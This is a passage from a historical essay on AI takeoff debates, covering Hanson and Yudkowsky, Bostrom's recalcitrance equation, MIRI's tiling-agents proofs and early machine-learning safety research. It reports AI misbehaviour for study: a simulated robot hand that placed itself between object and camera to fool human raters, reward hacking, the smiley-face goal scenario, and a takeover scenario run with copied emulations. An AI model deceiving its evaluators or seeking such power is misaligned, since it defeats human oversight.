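In this simple model, any *p* between 0 and 1 gives growth that neither stalls nor explodes, so a smooth takeoff does not require an exact value of *p*. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could describe a real AI by solving such equations. He expected progress to be full of jumps and bottlenecks, which recursion would amplify. His argument is stronger when it concerns the human timescale. The unit of time in the table could be anything from a second to a century, and only a small part of that range would look gradual to people. But as long as people do most of the work of improving an AI, progress is likely to stay on a human timescale.

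Yudkowsky also thought human brain evolution counted against steeply diminishing returns. As far as he could tell, natural selection had improved the brains of human ancestors at a steady or slightly rising rate. The later steps did not take ten times as long as the earlier ones, and a human brain is not a thousand times the size of a chimpanzee's. Hanson replied that the fourfold difference in size was far from enough to show this, and asked whether any published research supported the claim. Yudkowsky said he did not know whether anyone had studied the question.

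Yudkowsky also stated which outcomes his analysis allowed. In one, programmers with only partial insight build an AI less intelligent than they are, and it improves itself to the level of a very clever human and then far beyond. In another, which he considered less likely, programmers push an AI all the way to average human ability while it contributes little to its own redesign. He said this outcome would count against him to some degree. He ruled out programmers pushing an AI smoothly through the human range and somewhat past it without an intelligence explosion. He also ruled out the future he attributed to Hanson, in which many specialised AIs trade knowledge and grow together as an economy.

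### Testing theories on the past

Hanson objected to this way of reasoning. Any theory keeps some features of the world and leaves out others. For example, how hard a hammer hits depends on its length and the weight of its head, but its bulk also matters if you want to carry it in a toolbox. Hanson called such simplified descriptions abstractions, and thought people should analyze AI with the ones economists had developed over decades of studying growth and innovation. New abstractions are easy to invent, so he wanted people to test theories on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future.

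Hanson tested Yudkowsky's theory against past jumps in growth. He reasoned that if changes to the process of optimization mattered most, they should coincide with the largest jumps. The arrival of human culture should stand out, followed by writing and science. Instead, the arrival of humans, farming and industry seemed to have raised growth by similar factors. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help farmers. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson suspected that industry had to wait for networks of specialists, which only a large and dense enough economy could support.

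Yudkowsky answered that he had been talking about how quickly new designs appear, which population and output may not show. Suppose a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy and hunts 20% better. It could replace the old kind and leave fewer wolves, because the supply of rabbits is limited. Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his ideas to the historical record, he should have other data to connect them to.

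Both had a point. A theory of optimization that isn't tied to observable events can fit almost any history. But Hanson's rule gives little guidance about something without close precedents. In *Surprised by Brains* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined two observers who had seen everything in the universe except intelligence. One predicted that humans would design complicated things by building on one another's work. The other took this to mean that brains might be something like 50% faster than evolution. When Yudkowsky later asked how anyone could have predicted human intelligence using only ideas that had already been tested, Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it reasonably well.

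Yudkowsky also questioned whether economists had tested the models Hanson relied on in the relevant way. He withdrew his claim that economists treat discoveries as coming from outside their models after Hanson and another commenter pointed him to research on the subject. But Hanson's model of an economy with machine workers made labour cheaper without considering minds that think faster. Hanson said that the quantity of labour in a simple model combines the number of workers, their hours, their training and their speed. Yudkowsky objected that these are not interchangeable, because a hundred times as many researchers will not achieve what the original group could in a hundred times as many years.

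### Why one project might pull away

Hanson listed many factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Leads are larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, when early winners can use their winnings to win again, or when competitors start with very unequal resources. They are smaller when firms depend on one another for supplies, share standards, or can see what their rivals are doing. He thought information leaks explained much of the variation in past leads. The first form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every alternative, and humans left chimpanzees far behind, because the losers could not copy the winners. Farmers and industrialists could copy one another, so their leads were much smaller. Hanson expected AI to resemble farming and industry.

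Hanson worked this out in detail for the kind of AI he understood best, the whole-brain emulation. This is a computer model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to talk and work as that person would. He expected dozens of groups to try to build one once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than $1 billion. Most would fail, and the others would learn from their failures what to avoid. He doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The first emulations might also be too expensive to sell, and making them cheaper would depend mostly on many small improvements, so the first group to build one might not be the first to make much money from it.

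Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, thought a small lead could be enough for a government to take over the world. It might scan the brains of only loyal experts, run millions of copies at high speed, and test whether the copies stayed loyal. With billions of person-years of skilled work, it could disarm its rivals before they caught up. Shulman asked Hanson how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead would succeed in this way. Hanson did not give a number. He doubted that copies of ordinary people would stay united enough to support a strong cartel, and said Shulman would have to explain in detail how a world dictatorship would arise. Shulman's scenario is a local takeoff that requires fast, easily copied workers who cooperate unusually well, but no new theory of intelligence.

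Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff because he thought AIs would find it hard to learn from one another. Even if two AIs ran identical code and saw an apple for the first time, each might develop its own internal concept of it, as if they were thinking in different languages. AIs with different designs would have an even harder time. In 2008 a programmer could get databases of examples for a new AI system, but almost never the knowledge another system had learned from such examples. Improvements to a program's code would be just as hard to transfer. An AI that improved itself would therefore keep most of the benefit, and people could not use the improvements at all because nobody can install new code in a human brain.

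This argument depends on AI projects using very different designs, as those Yudkowsky knew of did. He allowed that AIs with the same design might share what they had learned, though with a fair amount of work. He added that anyone who expected sharing between different designs to become easy would have to argue for it.

### What the AI would be made of

Hanson thought that reasonable projections put emulations two to six decades away, between about 2028 and 2068. He accepted the view of most veteran AI researchers that success with hand-written AI was many decades off, so he guessed that emulations would come first. He and Yudkowsky disagreed only modestly on this point, because both considered either route feasible.

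They disagreed much more sharply about Cyc, Lenat's next project after EURISKO. Its staff typed common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. EURISKO had convinced Lenat that architecture was overrated and that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, so he wanted to give Cyc enough knowledge to start reading and learning on its own. Hanson found this plausible. If Lenat was right, an AI with a clever new design would still need an enormous amount of knowledge to race ahead. Hanson did not think Cyc was close to human intelligence, since it had so far captured only a small fraction of common sense.

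Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no real knowledge. He proposed replacing every English word in an AI program with a meaningless label and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, while Cyc could perhaps count and check some simple logic. Hanson objected that people could not hold a conversation either if someone replaced all their words with random ones. But Yudkowsky's main complaint was that Cyc lacked the hidden machinery that makes words useful. A trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "is capital of" and "France", but can't explain to the chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France.

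Hanson argued that knowledge matters more than architecture and that people would have to enter the first large body of knowledge by hand. Either claim could be true without the other.

Yudkowsky thought that building AI required a better understanding of intelligence. He wrote that an AI's basic machinery would have to do the same kind of work as neurons but need not consist of neurons or anything equivalent to them, just as planes don't flap their wings. He described the human brain as a giant, messy, undocumented neural network, and doubted that fast AIs would trust even an emulated brain to do reliable work. The only way he could see to get a safe AI was for programmers with deep insight into intelligence to build one that could change its own code with mathematical precision.

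Yudkowsky also thought that computers were already far more advanced than the theory needed to use them. He suspected that the right program could make an ordinary desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996, roughly as capable as a person, though he called this a very rough estimate with no real numbers behind it. This view helps explain why he expected such a sudden change. If existing machines were already powerful enough, nobody would have to wait for larger ones once somebody found the right design.

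### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the same themes in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to an online guide also called *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn the dispute into a research problem that others could work on.

Yudkowsky wanted to know the *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, meaning how much additional thinking ability an AI gets for the thinking it puts into improving itself. An AI can use its intelligence to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. These make it more intelligent, and it can use the extra intelligence in the same way. He described three possible outcomes.

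In an "intelligence fizzle", the returns shrink quickly. Suppose an AI that puts in *w* units of work gets back only log(*w*). With 1,000 units of work and natural logarithms, it gets back about 6.908. If it adds those to the original 1,000 and tries again, it gets about 6.915, and further rounds make almost no difference. Even millions of copies of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one.

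In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up economic growth. Each AI does at most a small part of the world's research, so none can get far ahead of the others by improving itself. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description was fair.

Yudkowsky's own view was that there could be an "intelligence explosion", and the paper returned to Fermi's reactor to explain why it might be so quick. About 0.6% of the neutrons from splitting uranium come out after a delay. Fermi's reactor needed these delayed neutrons to sustain its reaction, so its output took two minutes to double. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had produced the same multiplication factor alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, improvements that require a new chip factory are like the delayed neutrons, while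 rewriting its own software or renting more servers could improve it almost immediately. If these quick improvements were enough to sustain the process by themselves, they could cause an intelligence explosion. The AI might then become capable enough to build new hardware by much faster methods.

The paper used the evolution of human intelligence as evidence for high returns. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that each gain did not require exponentially more natural selection. In a footnote, Yudkowsky called this summary "incredibly oversimplified". It is also unclear how well evidence from evolution applies to engineers, who work in a completely different way.

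Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody knew how hard it would be to improve a general AI by giving it more resources or better algorithms. Earlier models of technological growth had not included machines smarter than people, let alone machines that designed still smarter ones. He did not expect a precise forecast, and he thought the date of an intelligence explosion was probably unknowable. He hoped only to settle broader questions, such as whether self-improvement would speed up sharply at all. In 2008 he had wanted to say that history ruled out a gradual takeoff, apart from a few small loopholes. Now he proposed that each side write down its assumptions about returns, so that evidence could show some of them to be wrong.

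The AI researcher Richard Ngo later raised a more general objection in his *3rd discussion* with Yudkowsky (2021). He argued that Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction, recursive self-improvement, without considering how much messier it would be in the real world. In his view, this had led Yudkowsky to expect a jump from very little self-improvement to a great deal, with hardly any time in between for people to learn and prepare. Ngo thought that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had made recursive self-improvement less relevant than Yudkowsky expected. He thought Yudkowsky was now making the same mistake with another abstraction, the idea of an AI as a powerful pursuer of goals.

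According to a summary that Ngo wrote and Yudkowsky had not yet checked, Yudkowsky agreed that deep learning had produced powerful abilities without recursive self-improvement. But he did not consider this a strong argument against the idea, because he had never claimed that AI would reach human-level generality through self-improvement.

The 2008 posts only partly support this. Yudkowsky allowed that programmers might bring an AI to average human ability themselves, but he called this the less likely route and said it would count against him to some degree. His stronger prediction was that programmers could not keep pushing an AI smoothly past the level of a very clever human without setting off an intelligence explosion.

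## Superintelligence and the research built for a sudden breakthrough, 2010 to 2017

In 2010 the Singularity Institute was still too small to do all the research it thought necessary, so it tried to interest other people. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) summarised the institute's views in a few pages. The institute still suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would require new insight. It accepted that an AI improving itself would find the easiest improvements first, but thought the process would probably be quick, partly because computers would keep getting better while people searched for the right software. Whoever found it could then run many fast copies on existing machines.

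Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, and Anna Salamon called this a "computing overhang" in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They added that a digital mind, unlike a human one, would be easy to copy, edit and expand. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these arguments to a far larger audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

### Bostrom's equation

In chapter 4 Bostrom asks how long a machine would take to get from human-level general ability to radical superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a post on this chapter by an online reading group that worked through the book in 2014, gives his three classes. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom would have called a five-year takeoff moderate, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing in 2014, would have called it slow.

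He models the speed of takeoff with one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the effort that people and machines put into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. *Recalcitrance* is how much of this weighted effort each unit of improvement takes. The equation is nearly true by definition, so the forecast depends on how the two quantities change as the AI improves.

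Suppose the AI does all the work of improving itself, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. At the start, *I* = 1 and is rising at a rate of one unit a year.

If recalcitrance is constant, an AI that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, so d*I*/d*t* = *I* and intelligence grows exponentially, as *e*ᵗ. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the added difficulty cancels the added ability, so d*I*/d*t* = 1 and intelligence grows linearly, as 1 + *t*. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, an AI that is twice as intelligent applies twice the effort to a task half as hard, and improves four times as fast. Then d*I*/d*t* = *I*², which gives *I* = 1/(1 − *t*), and intelligence becomes infinite after one year.

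| Time | Recalcitrance rises | Recalcitrance is constant | Recalcitrance falls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 months | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 9 months | 1.75 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 11 months | 1.92 | 2.50 | 12 |
| 1 year | 2 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 10 years | 11 | about 22,000 | – |

No real machine becomes infinitely intelligent, so if the result is infinite, one of the assumptions must fail before that point. The early figures are hard to tell apart, as with Yudkowsky's chain reaction.

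Bostrom's own example uses falling recalcitrance. He supposes that a roughly constant effort by people has been doubling a system's capacity every 18 months, which he thought was about the historical rate for chips and software combined. If the same effort keeps producing larger and larger gains, recalcitrance must be falling as 1/*I*. The AI then begins to contribute. If its effort at first equals that of its makers and afterwards grows with its intelligence, the equation, with time in months, becomes

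d*I*/d*t* = (ln 2 / 18) × (*I* + *I*²)

This reproduces the figures from *Superintelligence* that Thorstad (2024) reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis*: intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and reaches infinity at 18 months.

Bostrom expected recalcitrance to be high for some ways of increasing intelligence. He thought better diet and public health would soon yield steeply diminishing gains in people's intelligence, and that organisations are very hard to improve. He thought brain emulations would probably become easier to improve just after the first one worked, and harder later. For AI, he saw several ways recalcitrance could be low: researchers might lack only one key insight, an AI might quickly read everything people have written, or its owners might buy it far more hardware.

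He also expected optimization power to rise, at first because human-level AI would attract money and researchers. Later the AI would reach what he called the *crossover*, the point beyond which its own work accounts for most of its further improvement. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, though he could not exclude a slow one. This forecast is broader than people often remember, because a takeoff of several years would fit it.

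### Objections to the forecast

The reading group's host restated Bostrom's argument in ten steps and did not think it worked. The host considered the step about the period before crossover the most controversial. It requires growing human effort either to cause explosive progress by itself or to bring the AI to crossover soon. But people often put great effort into promising projects without those projects coming to rival the rest of the world as a source of their own improvements.

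The host's example resembles Yudkowsky's point about Engelbart's tools. If Google made its search engine 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, Google would make its next improvement only 0.05% faster. The host also checked whether more funding reliably speeds up a technology. Rich countries sharply increased funding for renewable energy research around 1980, but the measures of progress the host found responded surprisingly little, and some were almost straight lines. This is only one field, and the host had not studied it in depth.

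A commenter in the same discussion raised a problem with the overhangs. An AI that could read at great speed would presumably have read most of the internet already, while it was still a stupid program learning to read. Likewise, if more hardware was cheap and useful, the AI's makers would already have bought it. These sources of sudden improvement are large only if the AI appears at human level without having used them. Another reader suggested that programs below human level might be unable to read at all until someone found the right algorithm, but admitted that the argument would then need a reason to expect a sudden jump in reading. Language models later developed in the order the first commenter described, reading a large part of the internet while they were still gaining general ability.

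*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a post from 2018, made the same objection about hardware and repeated the older objection that experiments and factories would hold a superintelligence back. A defender replied, as Yudkowsky had, that the AI would quickly make its own fast tools, in this case from proteins it designed and ordered by post. The critic thought the AI would still need laboratories and large amounts of material, while the defender thought self-copying machines could grow from a tiny sample. Their underlying disagreement was about how much an AI could work out without experiments.

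The strongest mathematical criticism concerns recalcitrance. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) analyzed constant and rising recalcitrance and pointed out that rising recalcitrance produces no intelligence explosion. He wrote that Bostrom never mentions recalcitrance increasing with intelligence. This is unfair to Bostrom, who expected such an increase on several paths to superintelligence, but his argument about AI does need recalcitrance to stay low for a long time.

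Benthall then asked how an AI could get better at prediction, which most kinds of intelligent behaviour require. He took prediction to mean updating beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for how new data should change the probability of a hypothesis. An AI could calculate the update more accurately until it made no errors, and faster until it reached the limit of its hardware. It could not sensibly choose better starting beliefs without data, because those are by definition the beliefs it has before it learns anything. Any further improvement would require more data or better hardware, both of which the AI must get from outside itself.

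This is a good argument against the idea that an AI could become superintelligent by rewriting its code in isolation. It is weaker if the AI can rent computers and read. The existence of a ceiling also doesn't show how far below it present systems are, and exact Bayesian updating takes so much computation for most real problems that the room for improvement could be enormous. Benthall himself said his argument was not decisive.

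Thorstad thinks a claim as extraordinary as an intelligence explosion needs extraordinary evidence, and gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas get harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chips run into limits of energy, money and physics. A single slow step can also hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of a computation can run arbitrarily fast but the last tenth can't speed up, the total is at most ten times as fast. A tenfold speed-up of research would still fit ten years of progress into one, so bottlenecks of this size rule out an explosion within days more clearly than one within years.

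Thorstad also argues that Bostrom misread the history of computer chips by treating human effort as constant. Keeping up Moore's law between 1971 and 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research effort. However, this weakens Bostrom's equation less than it seems to. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. By the end, researchers were adding transistors about three million times as fast with eighteen times the effort, so the effort per added transistor had fallen by a factor of about 165,000. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, recalcitrance would have fallen steeply enough for the equation to give infinite growth in finite time.

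So Thorstad's argument also depends on his other claim, that intelligence does not grow in proportion to hardware. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, where exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If each equal step in intelligence takes another doubling of hardware, and each doubling takes more work than the last, recalcitrance rises.

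But even these results depend on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points gained multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. Bostrom gave no unit for intelligence, as Benthall noticed, and without one nobody can say whether recalcitrance has been rising or falling. The equation helps people see what they disagree about, but it can't by itself support a forecast of months rather than decades.

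Some defenders of an intelligence explosion accept that ideas get harder to find. Yudkowsky and colleagues accepted diminishing returns in 2010, and Thorstad notes that later models by Davidson and by the economist David Roodman include them. In such models, progress can still accelerate if AI adds research effort faster than the problems get harder. Whether it would do so could not be measured in 2014, because no AI systems were doing research yet.

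### Why MIRI wanted proofs

The Singularity Institute became MIRI in 2013 and turned mainly to mathematical research. Its choice of problems followed from the picture of an AI that rewrites itself. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, such an AI might have to make a million changes to its code, one after another, without a single catastrophic one. Suppose each change has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals. The chance that all million go well is then only about 37%:

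(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

Ordinary testing can't easily get the risk of each change far below one in a million, but mathematical proof might, because a computer chip follows its program almost perfectly. Nobody could prove that Deep Blue would beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, but an engineer could inspect the program and see that it searched for winning positions. Similarly, MIRI hoped to prove what an AI was trying to do without having to prove that it would succeed.

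People outside MIRI doubted this plan from the start. In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed it with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and two young Stanford researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic). MIRI (2014) published a summary and a 62-page edited transcript.

Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, said that the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". But he thought a safe AI would need a very different architecture, just as autopilot software differs from a program written only to get a job done. Yudkowsky was happy to use a learned vision system as a component, but he doubted that a large AI built without regard for safety could be made safe afterwards.

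He gave the example of an AI that makes people happy because happy people smile. Once it becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly, it covers the world with smiley faces. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible, since an AI with such a crude understanding of people would fail long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness, but its programmers would have drawn the wrong conclusion about its goal after seeing it behave well thousands of times.

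According to MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky also said he would have been much more optimistic that civilisation would cope if he had expected a series of gradually larger AI disasters that people could plot on a chart. If he had seen a gradual commercial route to an AI that understood human values, he would have left much of that problem to companies. He expected neither, because of "the foom problem". His forecast of a sudden jump directly affected what he thought MIRI should do, because it ruled out the warnings and commercial incentives that might otherwise have brought other people to the work.

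Karnofsky suggested that some problems would be easier to solve later, with more advanced AI tools. Yudkowsky replied that development might be too fast by then, and that an AI able to help a great deal might not be safe. Muehlhauser's reasons for focusing on technical problems depended less on takeoff. Other groups had taken over the study of strategy, and he found that technical problems attracted very able people and got a better reception from academics.

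### An AI that approves its successor

MIRI's best-known problem from this period is *tiling*. An agent tiles if it will approve building another agent much like itself, which will approve building another, and so on, like tiles repeating across a floor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff did the first work on the problem. Paul Christiano and Mihaly Barasz helped refine that work at a workshop in November 2012, according to the 2013 announcement *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*.

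The difficulty appears in a very simple case. An agent acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, using a fixed set of axioms and rules called T. It is thinking of building a successor that is faster but follows the same policy and also uses T. Its reasoning goes as follows:

1. The successor will act only if it has found a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
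3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The agent can verify the first step by reading the successor's code. It has to reason about all the successor's possible actions at once, because a successor whose every action it could predict would be no cleverer than the agent itself. That general reasoning requires the second step, which T can't prove.

The obstacle is a theorem by the mathematician Martin Löb. It applies to any consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove that a given statement is true if it is provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Adding that principle for every statement would therefore make it possible to prove anything, including that 1 = 2.

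*Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* explains the proof, which uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then 1 = 2". Suppose T proves L. Checking a proof is mechanical, so T also proves that it proves L, and by combining the two it proves that 1 = 2. T can carry out this argument itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves that 1 = 2". If T also includes the principle that whatever it proves is true, it proves "if T proves L, then 1 = 2", which is L. So T has proved L, and it follows that 1 = 2.

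An agent that uses T therefore can't conclude that a successor using T will be safe, even though both reason in the same way. It can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. But then each generation has to be weaker than the one before. An AI that started five levels above the minimum could approve only five generations, and starting from a higher level would only raise that limit.

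Several obvious repairs fail badly. One replaces the test "this action is safe" with "this action is safe, or T proves that it passes this test". The new test refers to itself in a way that lets every action pass, safe or not. Two other repairs technically work. In the first, each system in a chain accepts the next one's proofs only under a condition that seems, from inside the system, as if it might eventually fail. Agents can then approve equally strong successors indefinitely, but the systems also prove that standard set theory contains a contradiction. In the second, the axioms contain an unknown number that falls by one with each generation. Mathematicians can show from outside the system that the number may be as large as they like, but it is unclear what it would mean for a real agent to believe in it. The walkthrough presents both as ways around the theorem rather than as designs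 for an AI.

How much this problem matters depends on how AI improves. If an AI rewrites itself thousands of times a day with nobody watching, its safety depends on whether it approves only safe successors. If engineers spend months training and testing each new model, they decide whether to approve it, using evidence instead of proof. The problem also assumes an agent that insists on proof. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents tile. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched the first basic tiling results for such agents, specifically those that choose whatever has the best expected outcome.

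People interested in the work knew that it might not lead to a safe AI. One commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* called its usefulness "neither obvious nor certain" and conceded that whoever could build an AI might solve the problem along the way. The commenter still defended starting with this problem, because a precise problem lets people find out when they are wrong.

### Agent foundations and its doubters

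In late 2014 Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI gathered this and related problems into a research agenda now known as *agent foundations*. A central part, called highly reliable agent design, aimed to describe good reasoning completely and from first principles. Its problems included how an AI should reason about a world that contains the AI itself, and how it should make decisions when other agents can predict it or are copies of it. Another was *logical uncertainty*, or how to reason about facts that follow from what the AI already knows but would take too long to work out, such as a very distant digit of pi. The tiling problem became part of *Vingean reflection*, the study of how an agent can trust successors too clever for it to simulate. The agenda also covered how to specify human values and how to build an AI that lets people correct it.

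In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a mathematical result from its 2014 agenda, *logical induction*, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. MIRI considered it serious progress on at least two of its large open problems. By then MIRI was dividing its research time between that agenda and a newer programme, led by Jessica Taylor, on systems more like current machine learning.

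Daniel Dewey led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large charitable funder. In 2017 he set out his doubts about highly reliable agent design. He agreed with MIRI that some advanced AI systems might be impossible to correct once they were running, and that certain design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he and his colleagues had spent more than a hundred hours trying to write a more detailed case for the research, without producing one they found persuasive.

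Dewey's main doubt was whether the theory would apply to the AI people actually built. He could find no case where a complete description from axioms had helped anyone design, explain or repair an AI system. He gave the research about a 20% chance of helping significantly if it matured and people did little other alignment work, and about 10% after taking the alternatives into account. His remaining hope for it depended mostly on advanced AI turning out very different from the machine learning of 2017, so the research would be most useful if the decisive step was a new architecture.

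Dewey also considered other experts' opinions. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI's papers. Some found individual results novel and impressive, but Open Philanthropy came away with the impression that the work had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research. Dewey acknowledged that specialists can miss good work from outside their field. He believed philosophers had missed the value of MIRI's decision theory, which he considered a significant advance.

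### Safety research on machine learning

Dewey saw more promise in AI that learns from people how to reason and make decisions. This approach had come up in the 2013 conversation, when Steinhardt pointed out that programs could already infer simple goals by watching an expert drive. He expected people to develop such methods further as they gave AI tasks too complicated to specify by hand. The harder problem was how an AI should work out what to value, and Steinhardt thought people would have good reasons to get this right before AI surpassed humans. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on it, Steinhardt did not know of anyone, and Yudkowsky believed that would still be true in thirty years.

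Less than three years later, Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano and three others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They described accidents that could happen with ordinary machine learning, mainly using the example of a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, cover up a mess to avoid seeing it, or not know when to ask for help. It might also experiment with a wet mop near an electrical socket, or carry habits learned in an office into a factory where they are dangerous. They argued that researchers could usefully study such accidents without invoking extreme scenarios.

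Two of these problems closely resemble Yudkowsky's smiley faces. The robot that hides the mess meets its stated goal without doing what its owner wanted, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The robot in the factory faces conditions its training did not cover, a difficulty Yudkowsky had called a change of context in 2013. The new paper described the same kinds of failure without a superintelligence, so that people could study them in existing programs.

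In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind put learning from people into practice in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the better clip in each pair. One neural network learned to predict these choices, and the robot's program trained itself to score highly by that network's predictions. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, and nobody had to define a good backflip.

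The method also confirmed one of Yudkowsky's worries. In 2013 he had argued that an AI trained to predict human approval would learn everything that makes people approve, including ways of fooling them. In one of OpenAI's experiments, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera instead, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers noticed and added visual cues to make depth easier to judge. Yudkowsky had not expected to see many such small, visible failures before a superintelligence arrived.

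All of this was very small by the AI industry's standards. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and, despite Dewey's doubts, $3.75 million over three years in 2017. It also promised OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, $30 million over three years, though not only for safety research. At $1.25 million a year, MIRI's larger grant would have paid for perhaps ten people. The research for a sudden breakthrough therefore took few people away from machine learning. In the early 2010s hardly anybody was doing either kind of safety research on advanced AI, and some who were, like Christiano, moved from one kind to the other.

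The two approaches agreed on much of what could go wrong but differed more in their methods. The proofs about self-modifying agents require a program whose reasoning someone can write down as axioms, while a neural network's behaviour comes from a huge number of learned parameters. Learning from comparisons works on such a network without anyone understanding its internal design, so it was easy to apply to larger systems but gives none of the guarantees that MIRI wanted. Christiano calls work that takes such networks as its starting point "prosaic alignment".

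In 2017 MIRI began new lines of research, most of which it kept private. At the end of 2020 it reported that these had largely failed, meaning that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had enough hope in them to keep them as the organisation's main effort. This judgement did not cover agent foundations, which a smaller group continued. By 2024 MIRI was prioritising policy and public outreach. A reader who commented on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the change, saying that AI was now advancing too quickly for technical alignment research to catch up.

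## The argument for working on fast takeoff even if it is unlikely

MIRI's leaders expected a sudden jump and based their research on that forecast. On 12 August 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*. In it, they offered a reason to prepare for a fast takeoff that even someone who thought one unlikely could accept. They did not say which speed they expected.

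They first asked which speed people should want, and they preferred a slow takeoff. One reason was that safety researchers in 2014 were working on machines that nobody could yet describe, a problem Ord had called "nearsightedness" in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, published a month earlier. In a slow takeoff, researchers would have years to study AI near human level, which could make their work several times as valuable.

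Cotton-Barratt and Ord's more important reason was that many more people would work on safety if takeoff were slower. They could easily imagine concern about AI growing to match or exceed concern about climate change, which might bring hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before. Some research has to happen in sequence, so many people who start late can't fully replace a few who started early. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought the amount of extra work would outweigh this, and a slower takeoff would also leave more time for sequential research.

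This help would not arrive in a fast takeoff, so although the two authors hoped for a slow one, they recommended that safety researchers generally prepare for a fast one. Yudkowsky's earlier arguments from stakes and from hard cases did not depend on how many other people would help.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that the safety community had already "internalised" this point and had sensibly focused on fast takeoff. They knew the field well, but this was only their impression. Researchers who expected a fast takeoff would have chosen the same problems, so we can't tell from the choice of problems whether this argument was the reason.

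### A worked example

The 2014 post contains no formula, but *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives one for the closely related choice between preparing for AI that comes soon and preparing for AI that comes later.

The formula starts from ignorance about how hard the safety problem is. It might take ten researcher-years to solve, or a thousand, or a million. If someone spreads their guesses evenly over such a range, each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of success. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 then helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. One extra researcher-year is 1% of the first total but only 0.01% of the second, so its effect is proportional to one divided by the total:

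value of an extra unit of work = probability of the scenario / total work done if it happens

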